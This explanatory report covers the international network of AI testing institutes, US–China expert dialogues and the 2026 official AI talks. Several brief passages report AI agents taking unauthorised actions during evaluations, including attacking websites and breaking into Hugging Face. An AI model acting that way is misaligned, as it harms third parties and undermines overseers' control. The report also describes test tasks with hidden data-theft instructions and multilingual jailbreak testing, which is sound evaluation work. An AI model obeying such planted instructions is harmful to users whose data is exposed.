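The institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions for a reading test. The Americans told it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the prompt, and it scored 82.7. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's basic instructions and 73.3 with Britain's. The choice of instructions can evidently change a score by more than the few points that, by some measures, separate the best American and Chinese models.

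The last benchmark covered fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the American staff had supplied worked examples only in English. The members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

The second exercise put that idea into practice, and every member except the United States took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members tested whether two open-weight models would help with crime, invade someone's privacy or infringe intellectual property. They also tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Another model graded the answers, and then people who knew the language graded them again.

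The models' answers were slightly less safe in other languages than in English, even in Mandarin and Japanese, but generally within 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In several languages, including Malay and Cantonese, a model would open with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models tended to avoid a blunt refusal, which speakers would find impolite. An automated grader could plausibly misread both kinds of answer, and the members concluded that people still had to check its results.

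The human graders weren't perfectly reliable either, and some changed their judgment when they saw the same prompt again. Most languages had only a few graders, and the published results come from one run in each language. The exercise is therefore better evidence about how to test models in many languages than about exactly how safe the two models tested were.

In the third exercise, the same nine members tested AI agents. For the part on fraud and data leaks, Singapore's institute gave two agents pretend tools that imitated actions such as sending money without carrying them out. Some tasks openly asked for fraud, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction to steal private data. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks and how the members scored them.

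UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the better agent passed about 57% of the tasks in its best language and the other about 35%, compared with top scores of about 99% in the earlier conversational tests. An agent could fail without doing harm, by refusing an innocent task or, in some cases, by being unable to work the tools.

Two other models graded the agents, and their grades differed from those of human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks. In most languages, the models' grades were too lenient. These error rates are serious for a method that many testers want to use because it is cheap.

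For the part on hacking, British, Australian and EU staff gave two open models the same tasks and changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. In 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, the agents had run into faults in their virtual computers. The tests may therefore have understated what the agents could do, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overstating it.

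### A name without "safety"

In December 2025, the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) pointed out that the new name omits "safety". The British government described the change as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, talked about building trust.

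The two founding institutes had already changed their own names. Britain's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration had turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, also removed "safety" from the name of its consortium of about 280 outside organisations. NIST restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security, but it is hard to tell what else survived. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out that the agency had never published a record of the old consortium's meetings or achievements.

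The founding members launched the network to advance AI safety, but Washington's stated aims for it later changed more than its name did. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST said that CAISI took part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

"Measurement" fairly describes what the network's members had been doing together from the beginning. They were not testing for catastrophic risks even before the network dropped "safety" from its name. In the first exercise, its staff were studying methods and didn't set out to produce results about safety. All three exercises relied largely on public tests.

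### What the members agreed to

In February 2026, after the network had taken its new name, its members listed eight points on which they agreed, summarised in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to measure before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain their results are. Evaluators should also write conclusions that policymakers can understand, and consider other languages and cultures.

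Few scientists would object to any of this, but the members had found that undocumented choices could change a score by several points, so agreeing to record them was useful.

They left five questions open: whether an evaluation should start from a risk model (a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm), what to prioritise, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it. The question about risk models matters most for safety, because without a theory of harm, a tester can measure precisely how well a model performs a task and still not know whether anyone should worry.

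The network published the second document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It gives practical advice to third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they didn't build, including on how to choose prompts. Testers often try several prompts to get the best performance from a model. The network suggests doing this on 70 to 80% of the questions and keeping the rest for the final test, because a prompt chosen using the same questions as the final test may suit those questions and little else.

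The guidance also recommends that evaluators compare automated grades with human ones, run each question several times, and look for signs that a model cheated or recognised the test. Some of this advice closely matches the lessons of the joint exercises, but the members based the guidance mainly on NIST's evaluation guide, so the same advice might have appeared without the exercises.

The network's guidance doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret a result. It also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. It excludes agents too, although the network's members had tested them a year earlier. They referred readers elsewhere for advice on sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to keep an agent under test away from real systems. That same month, OpenAI's agents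 broke into Hugging Face during a test.

The members plan to focus on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Individual institutes have offered answers to three of the open questions. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about material such as biological or hacking test data. France's recommended first asking which decision a test would inform and which results would change it. Singapore's wrote about testing whole systems.

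Neither document commits a member to test a particular model, share a result, or warn another member about a danger. The network kept its technical work when it changed its name, but its members have produced advice for testers and taken on almost no obligations themselves.

The advice could still last. The United States did not take part in two exercises, yet its draft guide became the main basis for the network's guide. If testers around the world get used to these methods, American choices about measurement could stay in use long after American firms lose their lead. This would be consistent with Keohane's argument about institutions.

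### Looking for a decision

The best example of institutes testing a model together before its release is the British and American assessment of Kimi K3. Only these two members of the network published it, and they had worked together before the network existed. The assessment shows that two close allies can cooperate quickly, but not that they needed the other eight members to do so.

The network's methods also partly overlap with binding rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the July guidance cites that requirement. But in this case the rule influenced the network. Better evidence of the network's influence on rules would be a regulator adopting its wording or rejecting a company's test because it ignored the guidance, and the guidance is probably too new for that.

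The agent incidents of mid-2026 were a chance for the institutes to warn one another. In August, Britain's institute announced publicly that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions during evaluations, including attacks on websites. Little is publicly known about any private warnings between the institutes, but that isn't strong evidence that there were none, because governments would have good reasons to keep them secret.

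Some later events suggest that governments and scientists wanted more than the network. In October, Britain and Canada agreed to improve how they share information about AI security. They will send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. Six of the network's ten members don't belong to the Five Eyes. Britain and Canada also said they would explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, work one might have expected the network to organise.

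The same month, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Hinton, signed a letter calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI models during tests and to keep a register of serious incidents. The news agency Report covered the letter in *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The signatories presumably thought no existing body kept a good register.

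Supporters can reply that governments increasingly turn to the institutes for this work. At a meeting organised by France in November 2026, seven companies backed independent evaluations, with non-sensitive results going into a public directory. The British and Japanese prime ministers pointed to their institutes' expertise, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, calls the network one of the "most tangible policy innovations" of the AI summits and proposes linking it to the UN panel. This could make the panel less dependent on what companies disclose.

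### China's own association

China has never belonged to the network. Its counterpart to the national institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in early 2025 by Chinese research organisations including Tsinghua University. The association is a coalition of existing organisations, whereas the British institute is a government agency that does its own testing. Inviting China to join would therefore raise the questions of who could speak for it and who would do the work.

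China's absence looks odd because the network's members tested models in Mandarin in both the second and third exercises, and Australia ran an extra set of Mandarin tests for the second. Chinese experts could have helped with these tests as easily as Kenyan experts helped with Kiswahili. The technical barriers were also low, since most of the models were open-weight and the members published the prompts from the second exercise. A Chinese team could therefore repeat much of the work on its own.

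The political barriers are much higher. CAISI would find it difficult to welcome a Chinese institute into a group it joins partly to "counter authoritarian influence". Americans who shared testing code with Chinese colleagues would also face the suspicion that ended the nuclear laboratory exchanges. The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing bypasses the network.

The International AI Safety Report, which has Chinese advisers and a British secretariat, provides some contact, but commenting on a draft is much less demanding than debugging a test together. A Chinese team and one member of the network, perhaps Singapore's institute, might sensibly start by running the same harmless benchmark on an open-weight model and comparing scores. The scores would almost certainly differ at first, and the two teams would learn whether they could find out why.

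### Colleagues, budgets and permission

The argument for relying on technical staff is that they stay when ministers change. The lists of contributors are a simple way to check this. Of the 46 people Vij and colleagues credit with the second exercise, 33, including all four Kenyans, are also among the 70 whom Seah and colleagues credit with the third, about five months later. Australia used the same five outside organisations for both exercises, as its industry department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) shows.

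That is a high rate of return, although five months is a short time and neither list includes anyone from the American institute. The United States remained a member under an administration that refused to back either of the two scientific assessments. While that administration was in office, CAISI hosted the meeting in San Diego, and its staff wrote a paper with British colleagues on how to analyse test logs. So the network has partly survived a change of government. American staff kept talking to their colleagues about methods, but their institute stopped joining the exercises.

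The dispute over access in September 2026 is less encouraging. Companies give Britain's institute early access to their models voluntarily, and that month Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. Anthropic said that no organisation outside the United States had access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

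Later that month, it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British until American authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that, according to a US official, this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet the British had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of the month. Either the Americans had finished testing Astra first, or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

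Washington reversed the request in October. Narayan credited a recent summit and conversations between ministers and technology executives, so politicians seem to have restored the access, regardless of any private talks between the two institutes' staff. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

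Even a rich institute with good relationships can lose its access within weeks if one government objects. The other members are more vulnerable, since few come close to Britain's budget or its standing with the companies. If Britain cut its institute's funding, the network would lose both its coordinator and one of its strongest testers.

Institutes need political permission to test a closed model before its release, when they have the best chance of preventing harm, but not to test open-weight models, which have lately been only months behind. If American firms lose their lead to developers who publish their models, the network will depend less on Washington, and staff who already know how to compare their results will be more useful. But they would usually be studying a model that anyone could already download, unless its developer gave them early access.

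## Unofficial US–China dialogues on AI

China doesn't belong to the network of national institutes, so American and Chinese experts who want to discuss the dangers of AI have had to meet elsewhere. They meet in several unofficial dialogues, at least two of which began discussing the subject years before ChatGPT appeared. Supporters of one dialogue link it to a joint statement by the two countries' presidents, which would be a clear case of an unofficial dialogue influencing official policy.

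### Who meets

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began after a conference session on AI in July 2019, when Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, according to Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) (remarks at an event, in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, 2025). The first round took place that October. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams meet in neutral countries about twice a year, but met online during the pandemic.

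The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) draw more on computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists three later meetings, in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, each of which produced a public statement.

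Business has a larger role in the digital economy dialogue, which the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund convene. That dialogue also covers chips and wireless networks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes another series, in which retired officers and former officials discuss military AI. The Asia Society takes part in a Track 1.5 dialogue that includes Chinese government agencies. AI was one of several subjects at that dialogue's August 2026 meeting, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

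| Dialogue | Who attends | Meetings | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua | Former officials, security scholars | 14 rounds from October 2019 to June 2026 | Glossaries, policy papers |
| IDAIS | Computer scientists, governance experts | Four from 2023 to 2025 | Public statements |
| Digital economy | Former officials, academics, industry | Eighth round in October 2025 | Agreed recommendations |
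| Military AI series | Retired officers, former officials | AI on the agenda since about 2018, Thailand round in May 2024 | Draft standards for testing weapons |
| Asia Society Track 1.5 | Chinese agencies, think tanks, American experts | Third meeting in August 2026 | General discussion, including AI |

Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises four meetings with European experts in 2024 and 2025. The Chinese team would therefore keep some outside contacts if the American dialogue stopped.

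### Inside a session

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published nothing about their talks for the first few years. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, thinks this privacy and the dinners between sessions built trust. The members had also met in person before the pandemic, which made it easier to continue online.

Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos about how AI could fail. If American officers thought their Chinese counterparts didn't realise that a targeting system can mistake an ambulance for a tank, they would expect China to deploy such systems early, and might lower their own safety standards to keep up. Meserole says the memos helped to counter this reasoning by showing that experts on each side understood the faults. The reassurance is limited because the people who wrote the memos don't buy the weapons.

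The teams also play war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution writes her scenarios so that players can't tell whether China or the United States made the mistake. When the teams meet in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes play on the same side. The teams take turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that each team's choices revealed what it feared most.

In one game from the military AI series, a faulty algorithm causes a fictional country's weapon to hit another country's plane and kill the pilot. The players concluded that nobody would believe it was an accident. A former senior US official told DefenseScoop that this was a "big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had preferred to discuss general principles. The group went on to draft standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents. This is an American's account of what the Chinese learned, but the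 change in the group's work supports it.

Some exchanges went badly. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75%. When the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, he asked whether that meant one dead American. A former US official thought the Chinese official may have been joking.

### Two glossaries

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, recalls that the two sides in the military AI group misunderstood each other when discussing autonomous weapons until both wrote down their definitions. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had the same difficulty and decided to compile glossaries.

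The American and Chinese teams wrote separate glossaries, although Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, calls the result a shared glossary. The Americans published Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and the Chinese published Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Neither is official, though both teams took many definitions from government documents.

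"Autonomous weapon" shows why they needed them. The American definition, taken from a Pentagon directive, covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates it, even if an operator can override it. The Chinese team follows a 2022 government paper that divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least these five features:

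- it is lethal
- it needs no human control at any point in its mission
- nobody can stop it once it starts
- it kills regardless of conditions or targets
- it learns and extends its own functions beyond what people can predict

A drone that chooses its own targets but obeys a recall signal is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. It falls outside the Chinese category of unacceptable weapons because someone can stop it. If the two governments agreed to ban "unacceptable autonomous weapons" without defining the term, China could keep the drone and believe it was complying. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features in the Chinese definition, so a ban on those terms would restrict them very little.

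The teams also differ over "meaningful human control". The American team thinks it requires people who make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have training and a well-tested weapon. The Chinese team notes that the phrase is not an official military term, and understands it to mean that a person confirms critical steps, such as verifying the target and approving the strike. A well-trained operator who launches a weapon to search for targets might meet the American team's description but not the Chinese team's.

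In February 2025 the teams exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Some of the American definitions include numbers. For example, "existential risk" is defined as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or make at least half of global infrastructure or the livable environment immediately unusable. Numbers like these could prevent the kind of vague agreement that caused trouble in the nuclear talks. But many AI researchers use "existential risk" to mean human extinction, which is a far higher threshold, so an official who read both the glossary and a survey of researchers could easily be misled.

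Another ambiguity came up in the digital economy dialogue because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security" (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy*, 2025). An American who proposes talks on AI safety may be thinking of models that escape human control, while a Chinese listener may hear a proposal that also covers national security.

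Like those in the 2008 nuclear glossary, these definitions could outlast the people who wrote them, but they will need regular revision because governments change the source documents.

### Red lines in Beijing

In March 2024, at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, 24 experts signed a statement listing five things that AI should never do, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. These red lines cover self-copying or self-improvement, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks, and deception. The signatories included Bengio, Hinton, Yao and Fu Ying, as well as some British government officials.

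IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would forbid a model to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". A model could therefore do nearly all the work of designing its successor, so long as a person helped and approved. The statement would also forbid a model to "unduly" increase its power, but it doesn't explain what would be undue. Such vague terms probably made it easier for 24 people to sign, but a regulator would struggle to use them to decide whether a company had crossed a red line.

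On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Few scientists get that kind of access, but officials can praise a statement without agreeing to act on it.

*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes the group's meeting in Venice six months later, where it spent three days on enforcement. The group proposed that developers show their own governments that their models won't cross the red lines. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, an international body could set common standards, and countries could make market access depend on compliance. This condition resembles the ozone treaty's trade restrictions and would likewise weaken as leverage fades.

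The idea of red lines has at least spread among unofficial dialogues. In October 2025, participants in the digital economy dialogue recommended that both governments promote AI red lines at the UN. They also proposed that neither country attack the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure, and that leading AI companies and safety experts hold talks on losing control of AI. But nothing enforces the red lines. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the kind of act the Beijing signatories had wanted to rule out more than two years earlier.

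### Did the talks lead to the nuclear statement?

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged this the most significant result of official contacts on AI that had otherwise achieved little.

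Two people connected with the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue claimed some credit at the event in January 2025. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team, said the participants had found they agreed on human control of nuclear launches, and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed the principle. Andrew Forrest, who founded Minderoo, went further, attributing the progress to the glossary.

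Forrest's version doesn't fit the dates. Brookings announced the teams' agreement on the nuclear weapons principle in spring 2024, and the teams didn't publish their first glossaries until that August. The glossaries may still have reassured officials.

Kahl's more careful claim is harder to judge because Brookings does not say when, between 2019 and the spring of 2024, the teams reached their understanding. By November 2023, Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist, had told reporters that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). The experts might have helped to put the idea on the White House's agenda if they had agreed before then, but if they agreed afterwards, they could only have supported a proposal that officials already had.

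The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. China's 2022 paper on autonomous weapons, which the Tsinghua team quotes, held that acceptable ones must always remain under human control. That paper didn't specifically address nuclear weapons, but a government that took this view of conventional weapons was unlikely to want a machine to start a nuclear war.

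Nobody has publicly identified a memo, a briefing or an official that took the idea from the Brookings–Tsinghua talks to the presidents, though participants in such talks had contacts who could have passed it on. Kahl had served in Biden's Pentagon and presumably still knew people there, and Fu Ying had been a senior diplomat. A participant in the military AI series told DefenseScoop that former officials can "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues. Members of that group also met Pentagon officials before their 2024 round in Thailand and planned to do so again afterwards. The case for the scientists' influence on the ABM Treaty has a similar gap, but the Soviet position did change in that case.

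Neither government seems to have changed its position on human control. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that each side already favored the restraint for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. Brookings published this commentary even though it helped run the dialogue and would benefit from a stronger claim. The commentary gives no inside evidence, but it fits well with what is known of both governments' earlier policies.

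The statement would probably have been possible without the talks, since the Americans wanted it and China gave up nothing it was known to want. The best argument that the talks helped is that the announcement came a year after the White House's reported interest, even though the principle was easy to accept. China had long been reluctant to discuss nuclear weapons with American officials, and Chinese experts who had spent years talking with the Americans could have assured Beijing that this proposal wasn't a trap. That might have made the statement come sooner, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

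A participant in the military AI series told DefenseScoop that without unofficial dialogues, AI probably wouldn't have been among the results of the presidents' November 2023 summit, because officials needed help to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. This is more plausible for 2019 or 2020, when few officials knew much about AI, than for late 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for nearly a year and AI was hard for any government to ignore.

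The statement also leaves out much of the danger. Even if a president retains full control over the launch, an AI model could misread radar data and report incoming missiles. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He suggests dividing nuclear systems and conflicts into steps and looking for the risks at each one. Experts might contribute more to that work than they did to a principle both governments already accepted.

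### What rivals can safely discuss

Talks about safety could help a rival build better weapons. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish two ways this might happen. Participants could pass on knowledge of how to build more capable models, or they could reveal how capable their country's models already are.

Some safety methods pose the first danger because they also make models more useful. For example, developers train models on human ratings of their answers to make them follow instructions better. This reduces some risks, but armies also want models that follow instructions. Guest and Williams add that research into how models work internally seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts.

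The second danger is that delegates may reveal a weakness, even if nobody explains a technique. A delegate who admits that the AI controlling his country's power grid is unreliable has told a rival where to attack. Disclosure may also make governments race harder, but Guest and Williams found that formal models give conflicting results on this. In one model, more openness makes a race more dangerous, while in a later one this happens only when a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning.

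Experts in these dialogues still find plenty to discuss, including how companies arrange outside audits, lessons from regulating AI, and how an accident might become a catastrophe. A few technical subjects also look fairly safe to discuss, such as detecting when a model is behaving abnormally, preventing models from seeking too much influence, and keeping several models safe when they interact.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* recommends that governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep those capabilities from terrorists and other non-state groups. Governments and companies would explore standards for reliability, industry groups would discuss how to label AI-generated content, and track two dialogues would take up new approaches to safety. Leaving tests for dangerous capabilities to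 governments makes sense because officials can decide what to reveal, while a private expert may not know what is secret. Siddiqui (2025) points out that the two governments already had some common ground. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and China co-sponsored an American-led UN resolution on trustworthy AI in 2024.

Topics that are safe to discuss exclude much of what each side most wants to know, such as the capabilities of the other's unreleased models. They are better suited to building a common vocabulary and sharing methods. Guest and Williams also set aside the risk that delegates become easier targets for spies. Restricting the agenda to safe topics does not protect the information on delegates' laptops.

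### Familiar faces, official lines and access

One criticism is that the same people keep meeting. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* shows that Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua signed the statements from each of the first three IDAIS meetings. All three Chinese speakers at the Brookings event in January 2025 also wrote chapters in Tsinghua's 2026 collection. Participants who meet repeatedly may come to agree with each other while losing touch with people who doubt the value of dialogue.

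Participants regard this continuity as a strength, and Kahl praised the "consistent teams". Repeated contact seems worth having if new members keep joining, and the groups do admit them. Dong Ting joined the Brookings–Tsinghua talks in 2023 through the terminology group, and Xiao says the Chinese team draws on more than 20 experts, who cannot all attend every round. Members of the two delegations have also written together for outside readers, as Sisson and others did in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

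Another worry is that Chinese participants may simply relay their government's position. The Tsinghua team's entry on autonomous weapons closely follows an official paper, and essays in the 2026 collection repeat familiar criticisms of American export controls. The American glossary also relies on Pentagon documents, but Schneider noted that the United States had published more of its policy on military AI, so the Americans had less to gain by repeating it.

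The Chinese experts don't always agree with one another in public. At the January 2025 event, Lu Chuanying said that current methods would not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human thinking across most tasks. Xiao replied that some Chinese scientists strongly believe the opposite. This shows some independence, though Beijing may not mind disagreement on this question. The evidence would be stronger if a Chinese participant had openly criticised Chinese policy on military AI.

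Even when Chinese participants repeat an official line, it can be useful if the Americans can ask what it means. Information also flows the other way, and the former US official told DefenseScoop that he assumed someone at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans. He didn't mind, because the Americans wanted their views to reach Beijing and an intelligence report would get them there faster.

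The last criticism is that American participants can lose access to government when the administration changes. Kahl served under Biden, and many of the colleagues he could have briefed lost their posts when Trump returned in January 2025. But the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, which began during Trump's first term, have survived two changes of administration. They continued at about two rounds a year, and rivals have kept attending. The White House's renewed interest in AI talks in 2026, however, followed the alarm over Mythos, and there is little sign that the unofficial talks prompted it.

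In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, an American participant who used to work in government, answers the sceptics. Officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies, he says, so outsiders can develop ideas that governments are free to ignore or deny. He hopes track two supplies better ideas than official talks, but doesn't claim that it has better access. Xiao similarly argues that scholars should prepare while governments aren't ready to talk.

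When US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been talking for more than four years, partly to make official talks easier, and Brookings had just published a list of subjects the two governments could usefully cover. Ryan Hass, who helps lead the dialogue, later called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" because the two delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

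## The official US–China channel of 2026

The American and Chinese governments resumed official talks on AI in 2026, after a two-year gap. Experts from both countries had kept meeting in the meantime, so the new talks are a chance to check whether those experts prepared anything officials could use.

### One meeting in Geneva

The first official talks grew out of a summit between Presidents Biden and Xi in California in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister already seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI. Delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Washington called the discussion "candid and constructive" and Beijing called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but the two sides issued no joint statement and agreed on no project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

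The talks were difficult partly because the United States sent specialists on AI risk, while specialists on America led the Chinese side. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America headed China's delegation, with support from the technical ministries, and China seems to have seen the talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation and brought officials who worked on AI safety. The two governments also disagreed about who should write global rules, since China wanted the UN at the centre and the United States would not endorse that.

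Unofficial work doesn't seem to have helped the Geneva talks much. Two months earlier, scientists had presented their red lines to senior officials in Beijing, who were enthusiastic, yet the Chinese delegation in Geneva dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry. Jake Sullivan thinks the delegates meant it, because China cared more about applying AI than about building artificial general intelligence. That would mean the scientists' argument had not reached them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the talks, doubts that China was as uninterested or as ignorant of the risks as it claimed. If he is right, the argument may have reached the delegates without changing their instructions.

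After the presidents' nuclear statement that November, official contact on AI risk stopped. Sullivan says he advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but the new administration negotiated with China mostly about chips.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. On May 19, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at the time, and Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and that talks could start within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

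That would have been mid-July at the latest. On September 3, Xiao (2026) was still complaining in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments had not officially discussed AI in more than two years.

On September 20, just before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met a Chinese team led by Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026).

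Xi's state visit lasted from September 23 to 25. The seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House also announced both, but called the first the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list does not include this agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

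In a speech on November 10, Bessent described plans to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to create a direct line for serious incidents. He did not say whether the line was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump spoke the same day of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

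China's account, by contrast, doesn't mention military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

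| Meeting | What both governments have said | What only one side has said |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 13–15 | The leaders discussed AI, and officials will talk further | Talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors (Bessent) |
| Washington, September 23–25 | There will be a dialogue, with an exchange due by November, and an incident channel | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" (White House) |
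| Shenzhen, November 19 | The leaders discussed AI safety | Humans must be involved in military decisions (Bessent) |

Beijing may well agree with Bessent, since its 2022 paper on autonomous weapons already said acceptable ones must stay under human control. But without a text, nobody outside the room knows what Xi accepted, and Bessent gave two versions. In one, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other they take part before any "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but not the second. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored, as TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out.

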